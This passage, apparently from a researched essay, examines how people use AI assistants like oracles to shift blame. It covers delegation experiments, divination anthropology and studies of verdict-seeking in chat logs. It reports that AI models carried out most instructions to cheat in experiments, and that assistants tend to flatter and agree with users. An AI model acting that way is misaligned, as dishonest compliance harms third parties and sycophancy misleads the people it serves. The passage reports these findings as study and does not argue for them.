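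The vagueness of the instructions mattered more than whether a machine or a human received them. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a further experiment on taxes, which went to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a statistically reliable but small difference.

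Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current assistants. But the comparison shows that delegating to a machine can remove the need to find a person willing to act dishonestly.

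A vague instruction may also reduce how much other people blame the person who gives it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about one agent who told another to make money, and the second agent decided on its own to hack into bank accounts. Participants blamed the second agent more, whether it was the human or the AI. A user who sets a profitable goal and asks no questions could therefore feel less guilt and receive less blame.

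Lower felt responsibility is a plausible explanation of the cheating that Köbis and colleagues observed when people delegated to AI, but nobody has yet confirmed it. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear interpretation of the answers.

Another experiment gives this explanation some support. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less. They were also more likely to have generous attitudes, so the lower transfers are hard to explain by selfish people choosing the AI. The study suggests that generous people would feel more guilt about keeping money for themselves, and so have more reason to share that guilt with an AI. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it, but they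 may have formed that view afterwards to justify what they had done.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments that measured punishment for selfish choices fit together fairly well once we separate delegation from advice.

| What the decision-maker did | Punishment for choosing alone | Punishment after involving another source | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a human delegate choose (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.27 | 1.31 | 69% |
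| Let a die choose (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.64 | 2.98 | 36% |
| Followed a human's selfish advice (*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*) | 5.41 | 4.35 | 20% |
| Followed an AI's selfish advice (*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*) | 5.41 | 4.33 | 20% |

The two experiments used different games and scales, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The people who punished in Zurich were also the victims, while the American evaluators had lost nothing. Still, the order makes sense, because a human delegate makes the final choice and can be punished for it, a die determines the choice but can't be punished, and an adviser doesn't make the choice.

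By this reasoning, an AI system that actually makes the decision should protect its user about as much as a die does, or somewhat more if people see the system as an agent with a will of its own. Feier and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they studied mistakes. Delegating was often reasonable in their experiment, since a person who was bad at the puzzles helped the other participant by using someone or something better. That may be why they found so little blame to shift. It doesn't explain why delegating to a person gave no clear protection when it had given so much in Zurich. That is probably because the affected participant could adjust only the delegator's pay, and so couldn't punish the delegate instead.

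Whom a choice affects also matters. In most of these experiments, the decision-maker gained at someone else's expense, which gave other people a reason to punish and the decision-maker a reason to feel guilty. If I follow an assistant's advice about whether to leave my job and later regret it, I may be the only one who has lost anything. For such cases, Steffel and Williams's work on regret is a better guide than the punishment games, and it suggests that a person might still want someone else to have made the choice.

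### Small stakes and known facts

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. Köbis and colleagues showed everyone the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents. The most a receiver in Zurich could take from a decision-maker was about $17. Both results could change if a career or a life were at stake. A person might look much harder for an excuse, and the people they harmed might be much less willing to accept one.

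Researchers can't cause serious harm in order to study it, so they describe it to participants instead. Longin and colleagues' participants read about a fictional crash. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage, and they knew that no one would die. Levitt's participants made real decisions about jobs and marriages, but his study did not measure blame.

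Most experiments are also over within an hour. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most of the evidence on moral advice from machines comes from single laboratory encounters. Even when Bartling and Fischbacher ran ten rounds, they shuffled the groups each time, so nobody could get a reputation for leaving unpleasant choices to others. In a family or an office, people would notice if somebody kept blaming the software.

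The people who handed out punishment also knew who had chosen and who had advised, because the researchers told them. Outside the laboratory, people judging a decision usually have to rely on the account of the person who wants to avoid blame. A man who tells his family that ChatGPT advised him to resign may have asked it five times, or only after he had handed in his notice. The experiments measure how much such an excuse reduces punishment when everyone knows it is true.

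## What does this predict about AI assistants, and where does the comparison fail?

Villagers who consult diviners and students who delegate unfair choices can both avoid being the one who decided. If people use AI assistants in the same way, we should see six things:

1. People ask for verdicts more readily when the answer seems to come from no interested person.
2. They do so most where choosing for themselves would cost them a relationship or leave them reproaching themselves.
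3. They repeat or rephrase a question until the answer suits them.
4. They go on trusting the source after errors, because they explain the errors away.
5. They cite the answer to other people as a justification.
6. Others blame a person who overrides the source and fails more than one who follows it and fails.

### Reasons and tests

People have less reason to suspect a slanted answer when nobody seems to have a stake in it. Hong notes that the Chagga of Kilimanjaro prefer diviners from other villages. If the same holds for AI assistants, users should ask for a recommendation less often when they know the assistant's maker has a stake in their choice. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of users that the maker earns a commission on one of the options, such as a training course, and comparing how often each half asks.

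In Boyer's theory, detachment matters most when an answer will be worse for some people than for others. A bride choosing between two florists risks little, but if she has to choose which of two sisters will be her maid of honour, she has a good reason to want the answer to come from elsewhere. Expecting to blame herself should have a similar effect, since Steffel and Williams found that people delegated choices they expected to regret. The prediction fails if people ask an AI assistant to choose between florists as often as between sisters. Researchers would need to compare choices of equal difficulty, because people may want more help with any hard choice, whoever it affects.

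People may repeat a question only to check the answer, so the test, as with the Yi clients, is whether they stop at the first answer they like. Suppose an assistant recommends leaving a job in 30% of its replies to the same question, and each reply is independent. A person who wants to leave and will ask up to five times has an 83% chance of getting that recommendation (1 − 0.7⁵). If the same person needed three such replies in a row, as worshippers in Taiwan usually do with divining blocks, the chance of getting them in three attempts would be about 3%. Rephrasing the question probably raises the chance of getting the desired answer, because the new wording tends to reveal what the person wants to hear.

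Diviners' clients blame wrong answers on a poor diviner or a botched ritual, and an AI assistant's users can blame them on a badly worded prompt or an outdated model. Gershman's analysis, which Hong cites, implies that such excuses only partly protect a belief. Suppose a user is 90% sure that an assistant is reliable, and thinks an unreliable one would be wrong half the time. If the user expects a reliable assistant to be wrong 20% of the time, one error lowers their confidence to 78%, and five in a row lower it to 8%. If the user thinks bad prompts make even a reliable assistant wrong 45% of the time, their confidence falls only to 89% after one error and 84% after five in a row.

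The prediction would be false if users gave up on an assistant soon after catching a few errors, or if they kept trusting it simply because it was usually right. Users also may not hear about all the errors. The anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas points out in SAPIENS's *The Age of Digital Divination* that companies selling AI predictions have an incentive to play down their mistakes.

An answer that seems to have no author is also useful after the decision, because other people can accept it without blaming anyone they know. In the experiment with a carbon-offset charity, evaluators punished selfish people about a fifth less if an AI had advised the selfish choice. People who sense this are likely to mention the assistant when they explain an unpopular decision. But they may be embarrassed to have asked it. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that stigma discourages people from sharing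 their AI conversations with researchers. If people who have to justify the same choice mention an AI's advice less often than a friend's, that would count against the comparison with oracles.

The story of Claudius and the chickens suggests that it is dangerous to override a source and fail. But when there are only two options, someone who does this has usually rejected good advice, while someone who follows the source and fails has accepted bad advice. If the source had a good record, it can be fair to blame the first person more. To show that people treat the source as an oracle, a study would have to find that they judge the first person just as harshly when they know the source does no better than chance.

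### Do AI answers seem to come from nobody?

*On Algorithmic Divination*, a 2023 essay by Carlson, Wilenius and Corliss on CASTAC's anthropology blog, argues that algorithms display ostensive detachment because people already believe that "the numbers don't lie". A throw of shells looks impartial because it is random, but on their account an algorithm looks impartial because it draws on more data than any person could read. They describe a Japanese bioinformatician who picked a research question partly because a set of chest X-rays was available, and who said that nobody could see inside a model with more than a hundred million parameters. They think this opacity helps people avoid accountability, and add that OpenAI had not disclosed where all of its training material came from.

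The anthropologist Webb Keane makes a related argument about "godbots", a term Keane coined with the legal scholar Scott Shapiro for chatbots that give religious or moral advice. In *Are you there, AI?*, a University of Michigan interview, Keane describes one, AskDelphi, which based its advice on many people's reactions to ethical dilemmas. When Keane tried it, its answers were decisive and mentioned no complications. Keane says that if a friend tells you what to do, you know who they are and can take that into account. You can't do that with AskDelphi, because you never meet the people whose opinions went into the answer.

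But opacity is a poor substitute for ostensive detachment. Nobody suspects the diviner of choosing the number, because everybody can watch the shells fall. Users can't watch an AI model work out an answer, so they have to trust that its maker did not steer it. The authority Keane describes is that of a mysterious source, more like a medium in a trance than a throw of shells. A reply that begins "I think you should leave" also reads like somebody's opinion.

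Users also influence the answers they get. *Virtually Shamans* (Hau and Krause-Jensen, 2025) compares prompt-writing to ritual and chatbot users to shamans, who mediate between the ordinary world and a hidden one. If the comparison is right, the user is both diviner and client, and would find it hard to believe that the answer came entirely from something else.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, describe this among people in China who use chatbots to tell fortunes. They analysed more than 23,000 social media posts and comments and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. Users traded prompts and noticed that different ones gave different results. In a discussion of lottery predictions, one advised another: "If the results are off, keep correcting and refining it." Someone who does this knows how much they contributed to the final answer, but a friend who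 sees only that answer does not. So an AI's answer may look more detached to people who hear about it than to the person who asked.

### Differences from a traditional oracle

| Feature | Traditional oracle | AI assistant | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and access | Often a journey, a fee or a favour | Free or cheap, at any hour | Strengthens repeated asking; weakens the answer as a justification, since anyone can get one |
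| Vagueness or specificity | Sometimes vague, sometimes a plain yes or no | Usually detailed and confident | Strengthens citing the answer; weakens excuses for errors |
| Privacy or publicity | Often in front of kin or an assembly | Usually alone | Strengthens repeated asking, since nobody sees the rejected answers; weakens justification to others |
| Independence from the inquirer | Signs fall by chance, though diviners may adapt their readings | Replies vary with the wording and tend to agree with the user | Strengthens asking until the answer suits; weakens the appearance of detachment |
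| Real accuracy | No better than chance at finding hidden facts | Often right on matters people can check | Strengthens trust and blame for overriding, but gives both an ordinary explanation |
| A company as author | A god, an ancestor or nobody | A business trains the model and sells access | Weakens the appearance of disinterest |
| Ability to act | Gives answers only | Can sometimes carry out the decision too | Strengthens blame shifting; weakens the prediction about overriding, since the user may get no chance to do so |

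Cheng and colleagues emphasize that AI assistants are always available, give specific answers and tend to agree with their users. They think traditional oracles were indifferent to what the inquirer wanted. The way shells fall doesn't depend on what the inquirer wants, but a diviner's answer often does. In Bunyoro, in Uganda, a diviner asked to identify a sorcerer might say that the shells confirmed the client's suspicion, according to an ethnographer whom Hong cites. In 480 BCE the Athenians got a more hopeful answer from Delphi by refusing to leave without one. An agreeable assistant may differ from such diviners only in being more convenient.

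Not all clients valued vagueness. Hong heard Nuosu villagers complain about diviners whose statements could apply to anyone, such as that the client owned red clothes. Precise statements impressed people more but were more likely to be wrong. An assistant's replies involve the same trade-off. If a reply names the month a company will start hiring, the user will find it harder to excuse the reply when that month passes without any hiring.

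Privacy seems to me a more important difference than vagueness.

Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, group divination with oaths, ordeals and jury trials as ways for a society to establish an officially accepted account of what happened. Villagers at a séance all hear the same answer, whereas a chatbot's user normally asks alone. Some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed liked that. One said that asking a human diviner meant paying or owing a favour, while the chatbot required neither and was confidential. Another would never have asked a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow. A private answer may comfort the person who asked, but relatives who hear about it later have only that person's word for how the question was worded.

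A company's involvement should make an assistant seem less impartial, at least when users think about it. The Athenians sealed their options in jars when the Phocians controlled Delphi. But someone asking a chatbot about their marriage late at night is less likely to consider who owns it. Cheng and colleagues worry that if many people take similar questions to the same few systems, the providers will gain great influence over users' values, and users' decisions will become more alike. By contrast, most traditional divination affected only individuals or families, according to SAPIENS.

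The comparison with oracles is weakest when an assistant can act. A man advised to resign by a reading of shells still had to do it himself, but an assistant with access to his email can send the letter. Delegation is a better precedent for this than divination. In the Zurich experiment, delegation reduced punishment even when the delegate was a die, and by more than advice did in the charity experiment. Cheng and colleagues leave such tasks out of their study, so their account of AI as an oracle covers only part of what assistants now do.

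### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Carlson and colleagues write that accuracy is not at stake in divination, and they quote Boyer's list of other purposes scholars have given it, which Boyer offered as a complaint. Their claim about accuracy fits AI even less well than it fits divination, as one of their own examples shows. In September 2023, Wilenius's team of programmers used ChatGPT to help convert code from one programming language to another, and they could run the code to see whether it worked.

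If an assistant is often right, people have an ordinary reason to keep using it after an error, cite it to others and criticize a colleague who ignored it, as they would with a good reference book. To distinguish this from using it as an oracle, we need to look at which questions people ask and when they stop asking. We would expect people who want accuracy to ask for verdicts mainly on subjects where the assistant is reliable, such as employment law, and to check welcome answers as carefully as unwelcome ones. People who want to shift responsibility would instead ask for verdicts when a choice will hurt someone, and stop at the first answer they like.

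### Consulting without obeying

In a comment under the CASTAC essay, David Zeitlyn asked what clients do with the advice they get. Zeitlyn wrote that advice sometimes helps people work out what they want to do, even if they don't follow it.

Mambila clients also control a consultation by choosing their questions. Zeitlyn, who has compiled more than 600 Mambila cases, reports that people consulting about an illness do not ask whether the patient will die, because the answer could rule out recovery. Clients elsewhere in Africa withhold information from diviners and seek second opinions.

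This is a serious objection to the idea that people who consult an oracle have handed over the decision, but a weaker one to the idea that they shift the blame. Zeitlyn observes that clients can say afterwards that they were "just following orders". They can say this even if they chose the question, the diviner and which answer to act on.

People who use chatbots as fortune-tellers seem to keep some of this control. Lin, Li and colleagues analysed 1,045 social media posts and interviewed 20 users for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026). Seventeen of the 20 noticed the chatbot adapting its answers to their tone and expectations, and two said they expected this or readily accepted it. One interviewee, who was strongly considering leaving a job, stayed after the chatbot advised against quitting in 2025. The advice matched worries the interviewee already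 had.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the readings mostly reinforced what people were already inclined to do, and affected the timing of decisions more than their direction. That may understate the effect, since a person who was close to resigning but stayed for the year made a different decision for that year. The conclusion also relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

Some people seem to act on what a chatbot tells them. Religion News Service's *Can AI tell your future?* (2025) mentions a woman in Greece who filed for divorce after a chatbot read signs of infidelity in her coffee grounds. She may already have suspected her husband. But a Mambila client decides in advance which two answers the spider can choose between, while a chatbot's reply can include an answer the user deliberately avoided asking for.

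## How often do people ask AI to judge or decide for them?

People who use AI assistants for personal matters often ask them to judge or decide. In chat histories that 52 Americans shared with researchers in 2026, about one in eight recent messages asked the assistant to interpret something, make a judgment or decision, or word a personal message. The share is much smaller across all AI use, because so much of that use is for code, coursework and office tasks.

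Surveys give a rough idea of how many people ask AI for any kind of advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants reported asking a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% reported never doing so. The Conversation's *How tarot readers are using AI* cites a survey in which up to 87% of people who use generative AI used it for "personal applications", a broad category that includes emotional support.

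In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants spent a week asking chatbots for advice. Afterwards they felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend or an expert, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation in each case. Those who used an unpersonalized chatbot also became less comfortable asking people.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines people's ChatGPT logs and reports that users mostly treated it as an assistant or an adviser, on subjects from finance and health to history. But someone who asks for advice may only want to hear the options, so we need to look at how users worded their requests to learn whether they wanted ChatGPT to decide.

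### Eight ways of asking

Cheng and colleagues sorted messages by what the user wanted done and by who was supposed to judge. This gave eight roles for the assistant, in four pairs.

| What the user is trying to do | Oracle-style request | Request for material to use |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
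| Judge right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Express themselves | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

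An oracle-style request asks the assistant for the interpretation, judgment, decision or personal wording itself. Cheng and colleagues left out factual questions, fiction and business writing. They also left out messages in which people describe their feelings without asking for anything, though someone who types "I'm furious with my sister" may well act on the reply. Conversely, someone who types "Should I quit?" may have phrased it that way only to save time, and may want reasons to weigh.

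An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the messages. Two human experts labelled a sample of 219 messages, choosing among the eight roles and "none of these", and each agreed with the model on nearly three-quarters of them. Each expert agreed with 27 of the 30 labels the model gave for requests for a judgment. For requests for an interpretation, one expert agreed with only 9 of 30 labels and the other with 14.

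### Three collections of messages

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to three collections. They took about 60,000 English messages with some personal element from WildChat, a collection of public ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, has 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to various models. The third has 140,834 messages from the 52 Americans, who uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories going back as far as December 2022.

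In both public collections, more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding or judging were oracle-style, compared with roughly half of the requests about choosing or writing. The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because people usually ask a friend whether the sender of a text is upset, and hardly anybody asks for "a few ways this text could be interpreted". The even split on choices is more informative, because asking for options is normal, and people did it about as often as they asked for a decision.

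In ThoughtTrace, men made oracle-style requests more often than women, and people aged 34 or under made them more often than older people. In WildChat, the overall share of oracle-style requests did not change over the 14 months covered, although requests for options became less common.

The donated histories are better for studying change because they follow the same people for longer. Among donors' personal questions, the odds that a message was oracle-style rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). At that rate, a donor who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions one year would do so in about 58% the next. The estimate compares each donor only with themselves, so the rise is not due to new donors with different habits.

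However, oracle-style requests stayed roughly flat as a share of everything donors typed. Donors sent about twice as many messages each year, and 2.27 times as many oracle-style requests. They asked for many more verdicts mainly because they used AI more overall.

Whether the habit is growing depends partly on whether ghost-writing counts. Donors asked the assistant to write personal messages less often over time, which lowered the total. Without the two writing roles, the odds that a message was oracle-style rose 30% a year. I think this figure is more relevant to judging and deciding, since a person can decide to apologize and then ask for help with the wording.

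Even so, requests for decisions may not be growing. In work and relationships, the two subject areas with the most personal questions, requests for the assistant to decide showed no clear change between September 2024 and August 2026, while requests for a judgment, such as whether a manager had been unfair, grew strongly. Requests for an interpretation also grew in the donated histories as a whole, but each expert had rejected more than half of the model's "interpretation" labels.

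These findings can't be generalized to the average person. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

### What donors thought they were doing

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI in the past six months. Their rankings made them look more independent than their logs did. Asking the AI to decide came third in the self-reports but first in the logs. "Deliberator" came second in the self-reports and second to last in the logs. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their own most frequent use.

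The questionnaire's wording may explain part of this gap. It described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", which could cover looking up a notice period or a train time. The sorting model would have put those messages in "none of these". The gap for decisions is harder to explain this way, because "Decide what I should do" is clear.

The donors then saw charts that divided their own use into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Almost all of them accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" The same person suspected that they wanted something else to take care of decisions because they had too many to make. Another donor blamed self-doubt and a constant worry about doing or saying the wrong thing. These two sound like the people in Steffel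 and Williams's experiments, who handed over choices they expected to regret.

Most donors gave more practical reasons for bringing personal questions to AI. It was available when they needed it (81%), it was faster or easier than asking a person (65%), and it felt less judgmental (58%).

Twenty-three participants said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought the amount was about right. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would ask AI for fewer verdicts, and seven wanted to use it more. The labels may have influenced these answers, since few adults like to hear that they need to be told what to think. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone's behavior changed.

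### A partner labelled AI or human

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 520 Americans to see whether people treat an AI differently from a person. Each participant chose a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise or bring up something a friend had done, and discussed it in a short text chat. All of them chatted with an AI, but only one group knew this. The other group believed they were talking to another participant, and their AI was instructed to behave like a person.

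When participants' partner was labeled "AI", 20.0% of their messages were oracle-style, compared with 11.1% when the partner was labeled "human". About 65% of the AI-label group and 51% of the human-label group asked for a verdict at least once. The difference remained after the researchers excluded 68 people who had doubted that their partner was human.

The groups differed in more than the label. An AI pretending to be a stranger on the internet writes differently from one that isn't, and people ask different questions in response to different replies. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing only each participant's second message, sent after a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, but one reply can be enough to influence what a participant writes next. Sending the same replies under both labels would be a cleaner test of the label's effect.

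Even if the label did cause the gap, the gap only weakly supports the prediction that people seek verdicts from sources with no stake in the answer, because a stranger also has no stake in whether someone asks for a raise. Participants also rated the two partners as about equally trustworthy. They may have expected a better answer from an AI, or thought it odd to ask a stranger to make decisions for them. The experiment does not show how they would have behaved with a friend.

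Before the chat, participants in the AI group described AI with a metaphor. Those who chose warmer metaphors were also more likely to ask for a verdict, with the odds 55% higher for each standard deviation of warmth.

People who asked for a verdict at least once moved further from their initial leaning than those who never did, though they may have been less settled to begin with. The average shift was almost identical under the AI and human labels.

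Cheng and colleagues also reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to one of three assistants. One was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users and flatter them, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The similar rates for the first two suggest that people were not asking for verdicts in order to hear agreement. The two assistants that took sides also gave more verdicts than the balanced one, which may have taught people to expect them. If people were forming a habit, the gap in requests might have widened over the three weeks, but it did not.

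### Severe cases among 1.5 million conversations

A study of Claude gives a better idea of how common extreme deference is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A small model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

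- **Reality distortion**: the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion**: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant.
- **Action distortion**: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their own values.

The model also rated "authority projection", treating the assistant as an authority whose judgment outranks one's own. Anthropic published approximate rates in its summary of the study.

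| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare because the criteria are strict. To count as a severe case of action distortion, a user must outsource many decisions in several parts of life. A user who keeps asking "what should I do" about some significant matters counts as moderate, and one who asks "should I send this now?" counts as mild. Across all three levels, about 3% of conversations involved handing over some decision or action. That is still well below one message in eight, but about 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software, whereas Cheng and colleagues had recruited people who used AI for personal matters.

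The figures for authority projection are the least reliable. In most of the flagged conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor, and some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But in the next most common pattern, users wanted Claude to call *them* "Master", and the model had flagged these conversations by mistake. Severe cases also outnumber moderate ones, which is odd because cases should become less common as severity increases.

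Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels, so two people picking at random would be within one level of each other about 63% of the time.

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most likely to be rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three distortions, at about 8%, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software. This seems to fit the prediction that people hand over choices most readily when they could lose a relationship by deciding for themselves. But the ratings concern value-laden choices, and debugging involves few of them.

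The donated histories allow a fairer comparison because they separate personal questions about work from personal questions about relationships. I calculate from the published shares that about 51% of the work questions and 58% of the relationship questions were oracle-style, and Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between subject areas. So the prediction has little support so far. A proper test would need to separate choices that would hurt somebody from choices that would not, and neither study did this.

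In conversations with a risk of action distortion, users typically asked Claude for a decision or a complete script for a message to a partner or relative, and accepted what it gave them with a word like "perfect". Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their agency while Claude complied.

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. The proportion was below average when the user appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgment. This is partly because expressing regret was one of the main signs used to identify users who had acted. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

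The proportion of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have grown more willing to let Claude judge or decide for them. Another possibility is that as models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations could make up more of the rated sample even if people use Claude the same way. A shift between topics can't fully explain the rise, because it also occurred within the riskiest topics.

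### Asking again and asking another model

The clearest evidence of people repeating a question comes from fortune-telling. The users Li and colleagues studied mostly consulted DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that became very popular in early 2025. Their comments were most often about general readings from birth dates, tarot cards and other traditional signs (6,307), followed by romance (3,411) and work, study and exams (3,195). In another 1,470 comments, users wanted to know the luckiest minute to try for a rare item in video games where players pay for a random chance of getting one.

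Some people tried chatbot readings out of curiosity, because posts about them were everywhere and trying them was free. Others were anxious about something specific, such as a postgraduate entrance exam. One student preparing for that exam found that the readings helped with the anxiety, but called them "just a crutch" and did not believe them. Lin and colleagues heard similar reasons in their interviews, including wanting comfort after a quarrel and help deciding whether to resign. One person routinely consulted the chatbot before making decisions.

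Most of these people seem to have wanted information or comfort, and few of the reported questions look like attempts to avoid blame. For example, nobody would resent a player for opening a virtual box at the wrong minute. (Hong, who argues that people consult diviners to find things out, co-wrote the DeepSeek study.) But a reading can help to justify a choice. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees was already inclined to stay in the same department at work, and felt that staying was more reasonable once the chatbot agreed.

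An article in The Conversation reports on interviews with 12 tarot readers. Some had asked a chatbot for an "objective reading" because it seemed to have no motives of its own, and others used it to avoid pestering their friends. But the interviewees also enjoyed its "yes man energy" when a reading was difficult, which is not what they would want from a neutral judge.

Asking DeepSeek again was free, so people did, and they often lost faith in it when the answers conflicted. One wrote, "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers". Another was impressed when the first reading came close to what a human diviner had told them, but then repeated the question and got the opposite. Someone looking for permission would have stopped at the first welcome answer. These comments may not be representative, though, because people who stopped once they got the answer they wanted had no contradiction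 to report. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ling on users who kept adding context until the model gave them a reading they liked.

Later in 2025, people increasingly compared models. One user trusted a forecast about career and money because DeepSeek, Gemini and Doubao, another Chinese assistant, broadly agreed. This is weak evidence, because models that have learned the same astrological rules from similar texts should produce similar readings from the same birth date whether or not the rules work. Another user pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected it. When the user pasted the rejection back into DeepSeek, it agreed with Gemini. The user concluded that Gemini knew slightly more, but DeepSeek may have been agreeing with the last thing it was shown.

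Users' reactions to errors only partly match the prediction that people keep trusting a source by explaining away its mistakes. Many complained that DeepSeek had drawn up their birth chart incorrectly. Like the clients of traditional diviners, they kept their faith in the method, but they did it by blaming the AI. When one user got two different readings from the same birth details and began to hesitate, another recommended trying again with GPT.

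Vague or safe predictions gave users less to complain about. One woman described how her boyfriend, who was often careless about traffic rules, drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had got a ticket that day. It might answer that he was fine, or that the police had seen him but were too lazy to act. The couple thought it was incredibly accurate, though even a careless driver does not get a ticket most days.

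### After the chat ends

Chat logs show what people asked for, but usually not what they did next. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they would miss a user who resigned the following week and never mentioned it. They found signs that people had acted on Claude's help in ways that went against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, which they regard as a minimum. Lin and colleagues asked people directly. Seventeen of them rated how likely an outcome was, or how confident they felt about it, before and after a reading. The ratings changed by about ten points out of 100 on average, and five people's did not change at all. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed if people had just thought about the question for ten minutes.

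The logs contain even less about responsibility. In about 50 of the Claude conversations, people had sent a message that Claude had drafted or helped them write, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative, and many regretted it. The summary of these cases includes both blame for Claude ("you made me do stupid things") and at least some self-blame ("I should have listened to my own intuition"). A model wrote the summary and chose these phrases as illustrations, so they don't show how many people took each view. People who were pleased with the result, or who told their family that the AI had recommended the message, had no reason to come back and tell Claude.

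To find out whether asking AI for a verdict makes people feel less responsible, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for either a verdict or a set of options. Some weeks after the decision, they would have to ask each person whose decision it had felt like. Without random assignment, those who asked for verdicts might feel less responsible only because people who dread responsibility are more likely to ask for verdicts.

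## How far do people follow AI answers, including wrong ones?

In experiments, people usually follow an AI's answer. When researchers had an AI give wrong answers to reasoning puzzles, participants who consulted it adopted about four in five of those answers. In a British trial, three-quarters of participants said they had followed an AI's advice about their health, career or relationships. Both figures overstate deference, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer or taken the same action without the AI.

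### Measuring deference

Researchers who study advice on numerical estimates often use the weight of advice. Participants make an estimate, see the advice and then make a final estimate. The weight is how far they moved towards the advice, as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose I think I could earn £40,000 in a new job, an assistant says £50,000, and I settle on £47,000. I have moved £7,000 out of a possible £10,000, so the weight I gave the advice is 0.7. A weight of 0 means I ignored the advice, and 1 means I adopted it completely. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reviews older research in which people tended to stick too closely to their own first estimates.

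The same average weight can result from very different behavior. It will be 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, but also if half the group fully adopts it and the other half ignores it. The measure also requires an initial estimate, which people don't have if they ask an assistant before thinking about the question. It is undefined when the advice matches a person's initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

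When a question has a right answer, researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many people adopt them. They need a comparison group that gets no advice, since people also make mistakes on their own. When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can give two groups opposite advice and measure how far apart their answers end up.

None of these measures separates deference from persuasion, because a person who adopts an answer may have weighed the reasons and found them convincing. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change or remove the reasons and see whether people still follow the answer.

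### Planted errors

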